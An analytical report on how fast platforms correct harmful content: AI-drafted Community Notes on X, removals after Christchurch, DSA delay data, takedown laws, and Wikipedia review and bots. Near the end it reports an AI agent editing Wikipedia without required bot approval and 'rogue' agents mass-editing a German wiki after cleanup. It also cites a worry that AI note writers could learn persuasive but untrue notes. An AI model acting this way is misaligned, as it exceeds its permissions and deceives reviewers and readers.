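R Street Institute calculated that AI writers needed about a third as many ratings as human writers for each note that became helpful (304 versus 908). It also identified 7,040 AI notes that had not received enough ratings, and projected that 6,193 of them would become helpful if raters got to them. That projection is probably too optimistic, because it assumes these notes would succeed as often as notes that received a verdict. Contributors can skip notes they don't find useful, so a neglected note is more likely to be weak.

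In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes to make more use of its raters. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then publish a revised version. The revisions improve the notes. But according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, which covers the first three months, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The collaborative notes that got a verdict also took longer to get it.

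The design uses up ratings quickly because X treats each revision as a new note with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Even counting everyone who rated any version, the median collaborative note had five raters. The posts may also have been harder cases or less visible, since about three quarters of them had attracted no other note. The researchers suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, adjusted for how ratings changed among people who rated both.

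### Record times and typical times

X also introduced a faster scoring process, Lightning Notes, in 2024 and reported a record time of 14 minutes 33 seconds. It began piloting further scoring changes in November 2025. Faster scoring shortens the wait between the last rating a note needs and the note's appearance, but it doesn't make that rating arrive sooner. The record therefore reflects a case where many willing raters from both sides were already looking at the post.

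Typical times have improved too, though much less. In R Street's data, the median time to a verdict fell from about 7.5 hours in autumn 2025 to about 5 hours in early 2026. R Street thinks this happened because raters got used to AI notes. But verdicts on human notes also came faster, so the scoring changes may explain part of the improvement.

Miller and colleagues don't report how many hours passed between a post and its visible note. The closest 2026 measurement comes from Wack and Warren, who collected posts from January and February that users had asked Grok to verify. On the 968 posts that got a visible note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request. The fastest tenth of these notes appeared within 48 minutes of the request, including some that appeared before it, and the slowest tenth took more than 41 hours.

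The 7.3 hours are counted from when someone questioned the post, which was already circulating by then. The sample also contained only a tenth of the matching questions, so for many posts an earlier question is probably missing. The full delay must be longer than 7.3 hours, and the figure doesn't show that the earlier median of 15.3 hours has halved.

Adding R Street's six hours to the age at which posts reach the feeds gives a rough estimate for AI notes of about nine hours for the median post in the largest feed and 16 in the smallest. Successful notes may well take less time, since they tend to come soon after the post.

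Wack and Warren's data also suggest that ratings now cause most of the wait. Across all 4,565 questioned posts that received a note, visible or not, the median time from the first question to the first note was only half an hour. This figure and the 7.3 hours cover different sets of posts, because most of the 4,565 never showed a note, but the gap between them is large.

### Whether AI should rate the notes as well

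Grok answered users' questions in a median of 59 seconds. If AI raters could reach a verdict that quickly, the typical note would appear about six hours sooner. Six hours is one half-life for reposts and three for views, so twice as many reposts and eight times as many views would still be preventable. The gain in views is smaller on the long-tailed curve, where a note written one hour after the post would reach three times as many of the later views. By this measure, an AI verdict could be noticeably less persuasive than a human one and still prevent more harm.

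R Street proposes supplementing human raters with AI ones. Several models, trained on past ratings from different parts of the political spectrum, would give initial assessments that carry less weight than a person's. Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of X's Community Notes team, argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people should remain the only raters. They say readers trust a note because of who evaluated it, regardless of who wrote it.

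In a test cited by Wack and Warren, an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). A stronger reason than accuracy to keep human raters is that an AI rater may share the AI writer's blind spots. When people marked an AI note as unhelpful in R Street's data, their most common reason was that the post didn't need a note. Li and Bakker often saw this when their writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. An AI rater that made the same mistake would presumably approve the note. Li and colleagues also worry that writers optimised for helpfulness scores will learn to produce persuasive notes that aren't true, and such writers could practise on a fixed AI rater.

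The Community Writer provides some evidence on how well software predicts human agreement. One of its filters is a version of Grok trained to predict whether people will rate a note helpful. Among the posts where a draft passed all the filters, only 8–11% ended up with a helpful note from the program. Many of the other notes failed because too few people rated them, and the filters could be stricter. Still, if X had published every draft that passed, it would have shown roughly ten times as many of the program's notes, most of them without the agreement that Community Notes requires.

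That agreement would be hard to simulate. Models of left-leaning and right-leaning raters can estimate their views from how they rated earlier notes, but can't show that people who usually disagree have actually agreed this time. The estimates are also likely to be worst for breaking news, where past ratings help least and a quick note would be most useful.

Software already makes most of the decisions to reject notes, by discarding drafts and deleting weak notes, and a mistaken rejection only loses a note that might have helped. Software could do more without being given the power to publish. R Street suggests showing raters the notes of successful writers first, so that promising notes get the ratings they need sooner. Li and colleagues suggest that one AI could criticise a note while another defends it, so that a rater can check the evidence more quickly.

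They also propose reusing notes that people have already approved when the same claim appears in a new post. People would have rated the note before the post appeared, so there would be no wait for ratings. It is unclear how often this could work. Fu and colleagues found that at least 94% of health posts with a helpful note needed a correction similar to an earlier post's, but their test was lenient. It took the closest match among all earlier posts and counted it if it was closer than 95% of random pairs. Among a hundred unrelated posts, at least one would almost always pass. A wrong match would put an approved note on a post its raters had never seen, so Li and colleagues ask whether users should be able to vote against the match separately from the note.

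## How fast platforms remove harmful content

Unlike crowd notes, removals by a platform's own staff and software don't have to wait for users to agree. But someone still has to notice the harmful post, and that can take anywhere from minutes to years.

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live (*Christchurch terrorist attack and Christchurch Call*). Two Facebook executives soon published accounts of the company's response, Sonderby (2019) in *Update on New Zealand* and Rosen in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The time of the police contact comes from an interview with a third executive in Newstalk ZB's *Facebook responds to critics as they reveal livestream viewing figures*.

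| Time since the broadcast began | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | The broadcast ends, with fewer than 200 views and no user reports |
| 29 minutes | A user reports the video for the first time |
| "Within an hour" | New Zealand police contact Facebook |
| Minutes after the police contact | Facebook removes the video, which has had about 4,000 views |
| First 24 hours | Facebook removes about 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them at upload |

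Facebook said nobody reported the video while it was live, but Business Insider described a challenge to that claim. By Facebook's own account, the company took minutes to decide and intervene, and most of the delay came before the police contacted it.

The first user report could have shortened that delay. Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos. It had extended this to videos that had recently been live, but only when the user gave the reason as suicide, the emergency Facebook saw most often. This user was reporting a kind of emergency Facebook had rarely seen and gave a different reason, so the report went through a slower procedure.

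Meanwhile, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Rosen believes the video began to spread more widely from there. Removing the original, which had 4,000 views, therefore did not remove the copies.

Some people suggested delaying live broadcasts, as television stations do. Rosen rejected this because Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day and a delay would hold back the user reports that alert reviewers and emergency services. A delay only helps if a person or software checks the video before the delay ends. Nobody could have watched millions of broadcasts, and Facebook's software did not recognise this one.

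### Why software can block a copy but not an original

Facebook blocked the copies by matching them against a known file. Software reduces the original to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with a list of hashes of banned files. If it finds a match, it rejects the upload before anyone sees it. This is pre-action gating, with zero review delay for the copies it catches.

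A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, platforms use hashes that change only slightly when the image changes slightly. In a simple version, the software shrinks an image to a small grid and records, for 64 pairs of neighbouring squares, which square is brighter. Compressing the image might change two or three of the 64 results, while an unrelated image would differ in about half. The platform chooses how many differences still count as a match. A higher limit catches more altered copies but raises the false-alarm rate.

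Facebook's upload check blocked 80% of the copies of the Christchurch attack video that the company removed in the first day. The other 300,000 got through, so the check missed at least 20% of copies, and more if some were never detected. Even if each of those 300,000 had only ten views before removal, they would have had three million views in total, compared with 4,000 for the original.

Many copies got through because people had changed them. Some users edited the video to defeat the matching, while others filmed a television or recorded their own screen. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions and shared them with other companies through an industry database. It also began matching soundtracks, because a video filmed off a screen looks different but sounds much the same.

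Matching can't stop a new video, because the list contains only files that someone has already judged. Recognising a new video takes a classifier, a program that learns from examples what banned material looks like. Rosen says that Facebook had too few examples of such attacks to train one, and that a classifier might also flag thousands of livestreamed video games, making the real attack hard to find among them. Classifiers have improved greatly since 2019, but a platform that screens millions of broadcasts for a very rare event still has to keep false alarms extremely rare.

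Matching also ignores context. A news report that includes ten seconds of a banned video contains the same frames as a post that celebrates the video. Facebook avoided this problem by banning every use of the Christchurch video, including excerpts in news reports and in posts that condemned it. Platforms can't do the same with most political material without removing lawful speech.

### How long illegal posts stay online

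The best public data on ordinary removals come from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to submit a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database. Truong and colleagues used the 2024 entries in which platforms cited illegality as the ground for acting to measure the time from posting to removal. They fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays and reported the mean. The last column of the table converts each mean into the median of the same curve.

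| Platform | Entries | Mean delay (fitted) | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

The true means are probably longer, because the exponential curve underestimates how many posts stay up for a very long time.

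YouTube looks almost fifty times slower than TikTok largely because the two platforms were removing different things. Copyright violations make up 92% of the YouTube entries and have a mean delay of 276 days. For hate speech, the means are close, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. The gap is wide for child endangerment (88 days on YouTube against one on TikTok) and defamation (36 against five). On TikTok, terrorist content stayed up for eight days on average, non-consensual intimate images for six and fraud for 54.

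The longest mean delay is 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, for privacy violations on YouTube. YouTube probably didn't spend that long considering complaints. Someone may well object in 2024 to a video from 2018, and the database would record the whole period as delay because it has no field for the date when the platform first learned of the problem. Platforms' own reports for 2024 mostly give a median of less than 24 hours from notification to action.

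Whether these delays matter depends on how long posts keep attracting attention. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives of 105 minutes for posts on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. After 31 days, a typical Facebook post has passed more than 400 half-lives, so removing it prevents almost none of its effect. Removing a YouTube video after 12 days, the mean delay for hate speech, could still prevent 39% of its effect if interest fades exponentially.

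Truong and colleagues also simulated the spread of illegal posts among about 10,000 accounts. When removal took a day on average, users saw illegal posts about 60% less often than with no removal. With average delays beyond 46 days, removal had no noticeable effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation. For delays under nine hours, the simulation gave reductions of 95% or more, which is hard to reconcile with half-lives of an hour or two. This is probably because the model seems to advance one day at a time, since it sets each account's activity from daily averages. If so, it can't show what happens within the first few hours, and only its results for delays of a day or more are informative.

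### What the dates in the database leave out

The DSA database can't show how much of the speed comes from automation, because some platforms' entries contradict their own transparency reports. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram said in their reports that they used fully automated moderation extensively, but they recorded no fully automated actions in the database. X also recorded no automated actions, though its reports mentioned some.

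Automation makes removal fast when software can match a post to a known file, as in Christchurch. It may also make the remaining cases look slow. Platforms attribute more than 99% of their decisions to breaches of their own terms rather than to illegality, and Truong and colleagues excluded these decisions. If software quickly removes the obvious material under those terms, the entries marked illegal will contain a disproportionate share of disputed and overlooked posts.

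The platforms enter the dates themselves. Truong and colleagues discarded 2,949 TikTok entries that gave 1 January 2000 as the posting date, and excluded X because its data looked suspicious. Platforms can also submit entries late. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that YouTube usually submitted an entry a day after the decision and Snapchat on the same day, while the slowest platform had a median lag of 30.9 days. This lag doesn't affect the delays in the table above, which end at the decision, but a researcher who downloads the data too early will miss some decisions.

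### How much harm a deadline can prevent

Schneider and Rizoiu's model, which also counts the harmful posts that a harmful post provokes, starts with n, the average number that one post provokes directly. Each of those provokes n more, so a single post leads to

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

posts in total, including itself. The sum is finite as long as n is below one. Now suppose that the platform removes every harmful post at a time D after it appears. Each post then provokes only the replies and reposts that arrive before D. Call their average number m. The total falls to 1/(1 − m), and the share of harm prevented is

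(n − m) / (1 − m)

The figures come from two hashtags in the second half of 2022. For #climatescam, n was 0.75, so each post led to a total of four, including itself. Removal after 24 hours lowers direct offspring to about 0.65 and the total to 2.84, which is the 29% reduction given earlier. For #americafirst, n was 0.44, and the total falls only from 1.79 to 1.55, which is the 13% reduction. Even instant removal would prevent no more than 75% of the harm in the first case and 44% in the second, because the original post counts towards the total.

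Schneider and Rizoiu also calculated how quickly a platform must act to prevent 20% of the harm. They got 2.2 hours for #americafirst, and the same formula gives about a week for #climatescam. They therefore suggest sending human flaggers to the posts likely to provoke the most further posts, where a slow removal still prevents some harm.

These results depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that the platform finds every harmful descendant, including reworded ones, and removes each on time. The second is that harmful posts spread in the same way as everything else under the hashtag. This assumption is needed because Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to all the tweets and didn't label the harmful ones.

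### Deadlines in law

The DSA requires platforms to act "expeditiously" but sets no limit in hours. Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as its limit, but that figure comes from older national laws such as Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which the DSA has superseded. NetzDG gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days to remove other illegal ones.

An EU regulation that has applied since 2022 sets a much shorter limit for terrorist content. A platform has one hour to remove it after receiving an order from a national authority.

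In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The same deadline applies to any known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this in May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

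In February 2026, legal amendments in India cut the time platforms have to obey official takedown orders from 36 hours to three. The amendments also require large platforms to search automatically for "exactly identical" copies of the removed material and block those too (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *Explainer-What is Modi's automated takedown law*).

The next table applies Schneider and Rizoiu's formula to these limits, using their numbers for the two hashtags.

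| Limit | Where | What starts the clock | Harm prevented, #climatescam | Harm prevented, #americafirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | EU, terrorist content | Official order | 47% | 23% |
| 3 hours | India | Official order | 41% | 19% |
| 24 hours | Germany, until the DSA | Complaint | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | US, intimate images | Request for removal | 26% | 12% |

The percentages are too optimistic because they count time from posting, while the legal time limit starts later. Cutting India's limit from 36 hours to three raises the harm prevented under #climatescam from 27% to 41% if the removal order arrives as soon as the post goes up, but only from 19% to 20% if it arrives a week later.

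A one-hour deadline wouldn't have helped in Christchurch either, because Facebook easily met that standard for the original and the copies still spread.

For intimate images, the number of reposts is a poor measure of harm. A single view by a classmate or an employer can do lasting damage, and the distress continues for as long as the picture stays online. Removing the picture after 48 hours may therefore help the victim more than the table suggests.

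### Do short deadlines cause wrongful removals?

The main objection to tight deadlines is that they lead platforms to remove lawful posts. Reviewers have less time to consider context, and platforms that can be fined for leaving a post up usually face no penalty for removing it. France's Constitutional Council struck down the 24-hour removal deadline in the Loi Avia in 2020 partly for this reason. It found that deciding whether a post is illegal often requires judgement, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a court to rule.

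Moderators already worked quickly without such laws. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that a moderator at a large platform handles 600 to 800 claims a day, which is less than a minute per claim over an eight-hour shift. A 24-hour limit makes it harder to set a difficult case aside for a lawyer, though it doesn't force anyone to decide in under a minute.

A study of comments on Facebook and YouTube is often cited as evidence of over-removal. Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* reports the study's main finding, that most of the deleted comments were legal speech. In the figures that Truong and colleagues reproduce, legal comments made up 87.5% to 99.7% of those that disappeared over two weeks in 2023.

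This is weak evidence about deadlines. The researchers counted every comment that vanished, including those deleted by commenters or page owners. Platforms may also remove legal comments, such as spam, under their own rules. Comparing countries is a better test. In Germany, which had a 24-hour law, about 99% of the vanished comments were legal, compared with about 95% in Sweden, which had no such law. Critics of deadlines would predict a difference in this direction, but it is small, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

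Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to more legal requests. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, cites government figures that officials sent about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms between March and July. The periods don't quite match, but even if every address had belonged to Meta, the company would have restricted roughly 18 items for each one.

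The three-hour limit also seems to have removed a human check. Meta has reportedly connected its systems to the government's takedown portal so that it can carry out orders without review by its employees (Iyer, 2026, *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*). The rules require "appropriate human oversight" of the automated tools, but periodically auditing a tool does not replace having someone read an order before it takes effect.

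In November 2026, the youth wing of India's opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government. The youth wing says Meta blocked a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute that had in common only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. Meta told the party that it is politically neutral and only follows Indian law. The Delhi High Court has adjourned the case until 18 January. The legal news site LiveLaw has brought a separate case over two blocked videos about Supreme Court proceedings (LiveLaw, 2026).

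Meta and the party could both be right about the matching. Officials might order the removal of a post containing a photograph of Gandhi that a party worker has also used in a birthday greeting. Software that compares only pictures would find an exact match, even though the two posts say completely different things. Facebook accepted the same failure to consider context for the Christchurch video, but here it would affect ordinary politics. Exact matching would also repeat any mistake in the original order.

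Nobody has published the share of the 5.44 million restrictions that were wrong. The lawsuits cover a small number of restrictions, chosen by people who objected to them, so they show what kinds of errors to look for but not how common those errors are. They also don't isolate the effect of the shorter deadline, because India made copy matching compulsory at the same time.

### Slowing a post while someone decides

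Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases. For the rest, a platform could show the post to fewer people while a reviewer takes the time to decide. *Remove or Reduce* defends such demotion on human-rights grounds, arguing that a platform should restrict speech no more than it needs to to prevent the harm. Demotion suits material that becomes harmful mainly when many people see it. It isn't enough for a video of a massacre, which can do harm even to a small audience.

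An invented example shows the benefit of demoting a doubtful post while it awaits review. Goldstein and colleagues found that Facebook posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, which corresponds to a half-life of nine hours if engagement fades exponentially. Suppose software demotes a post after one hour, cutting its further engagement by 80%, and a reviewer finds it harmful and removes it after 24 hours. Demotion and removal together prevent 77% of the post's engagement. Removal at 24 hours alone would prevent only 16%, and removal at one hour would prevent 93%.

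If the post turns out to be harmless, however, it has already lost 61% of its engagement to demotion. That is less than the 93% it would lose to permanent removal, but lifting the demotion won't restore most of the lost engagement. The software that decides which posts to demote therefore still needs a low false-alarm rate.

Correcting a wrongful removal also takes time, and the review starts only when the author learns what happened. In many of the Indian cases, Meta's notices mentioned a legal request or an automated system without naming the authority or offering an appeal. Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* lists India among the few places where it doesn't tell users which authority asked for a restriction, and gives legal obligations and regulatory considerations as the main reasons. An Indian High Court ruled in October 2026 that natural justice requires notifying the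 users affected, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Meta reinstated some of the Congress posts, but most readers have no use for a birthday greeting or a call to a protest after the day has passed.

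## Wikipedia: publishing first or holding edits for review

Social media platforms usually publish a post first and review it later, if at all. Wikipedia has tried reviewing article edits both before and after publication. In most of its language editions, an edit appears as soon as its author saves it, and anyone who objects can revert it to the previous version. About 25 editions have instead held edits by new and logged-out users until a trusted editor approves them.

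### When the anti-vandalism bot went down

One person can revert an edit without the agreement among several people that a Community Note needs. If the edit's author objects, the two sides debate it on the article's discussion page, so only disputed edits go through the slow search for consensus.

Software can revert edits too. The best-known program that does this on English Wikipedia is ClueBot NG, which looks for vandalism and removes it without human approval. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment to compare how quickly bots, people using patrol tools and unassisted people reverted edits.

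According to a summary in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), most of the bots' reverts came within a minute of the edit. When ClueBot NG was down, no other tool took over this early work, and the median time to revert nearly doubled. Human patrollers at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually removed about as many bad edits as usual, so the bot's main contribution was speed.

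That speed matters because many articles attract readers at a fairly steady rate, while interest in a post on X fades within hours. The harm from a bad edit to such an article therefore grows in proportion to how long it stays up. For example, if an article gets 2,400 views a day, about two readers would see vandalism that lasts one minute, and 300 would see it if it lasted three hours.

The doubled median probably understates the added delay for edits ClueBot NG would have caught, because it covers all reverts, including those that people made whether or not the bot was running. With the bot down, an edit it would have removed in under a minute stayed up until a person noticed it.

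### Automated patrol today

ClueBot NG still runs continuously, now alongside other software. Edit filters apply simple rules before an edit is saved, and can block the edit, tag it for review or warn its author. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, developed ORES, a machine-learning service that estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Volunteers use tools such as Huggle to find and revert vandalism that the bots leave behind. This is a form of escalation, in which software handles the obvious cases and leaves the rest to people.

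The bots themselves need approval before they start, and any administrator can stop ClueBot NG by changing a setting on a wiki page to "False", according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. Its reverts are ordinary edits, so people can undo its mistakes as easily as they undo vandalism.

A mistaken revert can still drive away the person whose edit it removed. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that automated quality control worsened the experience of new contributors and reduced the number of active editors on English Wikipedia.

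### What holding edits achieved

German Wikipedia began holding some edits for review in 2008, using a system called Flagged Revisions. After a year's trial, its editors voted 905 to 362 to keep the system. It publishes edits by trusted users immediately and puts everyone else's in a queue. Until a reviewer acts, most readers see the last approved version. The reviewer can approve the edit, improve it first or revert it. Registered users gain trusted status automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment, but logged-out users never do.

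In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) measured the effects in 17 language editions. For each edition, they compared the 12 months before the system started with the 12 months after, adjusting for the existing trend. They counted an edit as bad if someone later reverted it, and as visible if the public could see it before the revert.

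The table shows the immediate change in each measure in standard deviations, which measure how much an edition's monthly figures vary. Using this unit lets small and large editions count equally.

| Editors | Visible bad edits | All bad edits | Share of edits that were bad | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.63 |
| Registered, first edits | −1.76 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
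| Registered, returning | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

A fall of 1.78 is very large on this scale. A monthly count that stayed at one level for a year and at a lower level for the next would fall by exactly two standard deviations. The change when the system started accounts for most of the variation over the two years, though the figure doesn't measure what percentage of bad edits disappeared from view.

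This effect is partly due to the design, because edits that reviewers reject never become visible. The result does show that reviewers caught most of the edits that editors would otherwise have reverted later. It does not measure plausible falsehoods that nobody recognised under either system.

The quality of the edits people submitted did not clearly change. Supporters had hoped that vandals would give up once their edits no longer appeared publicly, and that newcomers would take more care. Logged-out users submitted fewer bad edits, but they also submitted fewer edits overall, so the share that was bad stayed about the same. The system therefore seems to have discouraged both careful and careless contributors.

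Tran and colleagues treat the fall in edits by logged-out users as weak evidence because they say it is not significant after correcting for multiple tests. But the p-value they report, 0.003, is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the fall deserves more weight than they give it. They also estimate that their method would usually miss changes much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so quality could have modestly improved or worsened without being detected.

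### Did newcomers leave?

Seeing a change appear at once is one of the pleasures of editing Wikipedia, and holding edits for review removes it. To test whether this drove new editors away, Tran and colleagues followed nearly two million people who made their first edit in the 90 days before or after the system was introduced, and checked whether each came back for a second session within 60 days.

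Before the system started, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits were never published returned. The system reduced that rate by 2%, or about one percentage point by the model's coefficients. For registered newcomers whose first edits were published, the coefficients imply almost no change. In 2017, Hungarian Wikipedia's administrators switched the system off for a while to see whether more newcomers would stay, and noticed no difference.

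By contrast, an earlier study, *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014), concluded that pre-publication review made newcomers to English Wikipedia less productive. The two results can both be right, because the earlier study covered the review of whole draft articles, which take a newcomer far more work than an edit, so a refusal probably hurts more.

The length of the wait may also matter. Tran and colleagues looked only at the first 90 days for newcomers, and some editions later developed much longer queues. A newcomer may hardly notice a half-hour wait for approval, but after a month has probably forgotten the article.

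### How long edits wait for approval

Waiting times differ enormously between editions. Tran and colleagues collected these figures from the editions' own statistics pages for their 2024 study.

| Edition | Median wait | Mean wait | Slowest 5% wait longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 10 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 26 hours | 5 days |
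| Russian | 14 days | 20 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 62 days | 170 days |

These waits are probably for edits by logged-out users, because the German page gives a median and percentiles only for that group. The study instead labels them as waits for pages with edits still pending.

German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) gives a median review wait of 29 minutes and a mean of nearly 27 hours for edits by logged-out users on 29 June 2024. A tenth of these edits waited more than 15 hours, and a twentieth more than three and a half days. But 7,579 articles still had edits pending, and the oldest pending edit in each had waited almost 13 days on average.

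A snapshot of a review queue makes typical waits look longer than they are, because slow cases stay in the queue longer. Suppose 100 edits arrive each day, of which 99 wait half an hour and one waits 30 days. At any moment, about two of the quick edits and 30 of the slow ones are in the queue. An auditor who looked only at the queue would conclude that nearly every edit waits a month.

The number of reviewers explains some of the gap in waiting times between editions. In the 2022 study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 users with review rights, about eight times as many as Russian Wikipedia's 2,422, but the Russian edition's median wait was more than 150 times as long.

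Waits can grow this sharply once reviewers fall behind. If 1,000 edits arrive each day, the queue stays short when reviewers can handle 1,010, but when they can handle only 990, it grows by ten a day and reaches 3,650 after a year. Even a small shortage of reviewers creates a backlog that won't clear unless more people help or fewer edits need approval.

The backlog also delays good work by trusted editors. When they build on a pending edit, most readers can't see the new version either, because it includes the unreviewed change. The public version of the article can become badly out of date, which is a serious problem during breaking news. Some small editions asked to show readers the latest version even when nobody had reviewed it. This removed the delay but made vandalism visible again.

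### Why English Wikipedia holds edits on only a few pages

English Wikipedia's editors decided in 2009 that they couldn't review edits to every article. After years of trials and votes, they settled on a limited form of review called Pending Changes, mainly for articles that few people edit but vandals often target. On busier pages under attack, administrators can prevent new and logged-out users from editing. One objection to Pending Changes is that a page usually qualifies only after vandals have damaged it repeatedly.

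In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing Flagged Revisions on more wikis because of technical problems and the staff time it required. Some people at the foundation also believed that the system harmed Wikipedia. One employee told Tran and colleagues that he had asked for data supporting this belief and nobody could point to any; the evidence from the 17 editions was not available until 2022.

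A rough calculation supports holding edits only where a bad one would be unusually harmful. Suppose one in five edits by logged-out users is bad, and a bad edit stays visible for three hours on average if published first. Suppose also that reviewing edits before publication would catch every bad one but delay all edits by 26.7 hours, the German average. Per edit, review would prevent 0.6 hours of visible bad material and cause 21.4 hours in which a good change is missing. Review is therefore worthwhile only if an hour of the bad material does at least about 36 times as much harm as an hour without the good change.

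Most vandalism probably falls short of that ratio. A reader who finds a swear word in an article about a river loses little, and a corrected date is useful immediately. A false accusation against a living person could easily exceed the ratio. The answer also depends on how quickly people revert bad edits. If they took 30 hours on average instead of three, the required ratio would fall below four.

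### Where a revert comes too late

Publishing first works for most edits because Wikipedia keeps every version of an article and lets almost anyone restore an earlier one. But once people have read a bad edit, a revert falls short of what Waghmare and Sufi call exact restoration, because it can't change what those readers already believe.

In May 2005, an anonymous editor wrote in the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that he had once been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The false claim stayed up for more than four months. Two other websites had copied the article and kept showing the claim for about three weeks after Wikipedia removed it. Wikipedia's editors could not revert those copies.

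Holding the edit for review would have helped only if the reviewer had doubted the claim. Reviewers in several editions disagree about whether their job is to check facts or only to stop obvious vandalism. One English Wikipedia editor asked what a reviewer should do if a vandal cites a printed book for a lurid claim about someone's daughter. Looking for the book could take days, but approving the edit without looking would give the claim a reviewer's endorsement.

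AI agents can also make edits that are plausible enough to pass a quick check. In the first week of March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia and created several articles. It had not applied for the approval that bots need, and editors initially accepted some of its changes, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March, at most five days after it began editing. An editor then blocked the account.

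The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* points out that the agent worked at about the pace of a human editor, so a rule against rapid, bot-like editing would not have caught it. The agent also admitted what it was when questioned. Five days is therefore probably a poor guide to how long a better disguised agent could continue. Later that month, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions. The ban makes reverts easier to justify, but someone still has to notice the edit.

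Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, also worried about volume, telling Reporters' Lab (2026) that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day." *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a small German wiki, unconnected to Wikipedia, where AI agents began posting on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June, and the agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. At ten seconds per revert, a person would need about 36 hours to undo that week's edits one by one.

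## Trading limits and payment holds

A single editor can restore an old version of a Wikipedia article, but a share purchase or bank transfer is harder to reverse because someone else now has the money. Financial firms were also letting software act faster than people long before AI agents existed. They therefore rely on automatic checks before an order or payment goes out, and on pauses, holds and refunds when those checks aren't enough.

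### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

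Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, counted the shares traded and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg without it.

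In late July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

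From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake before it lost any money. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

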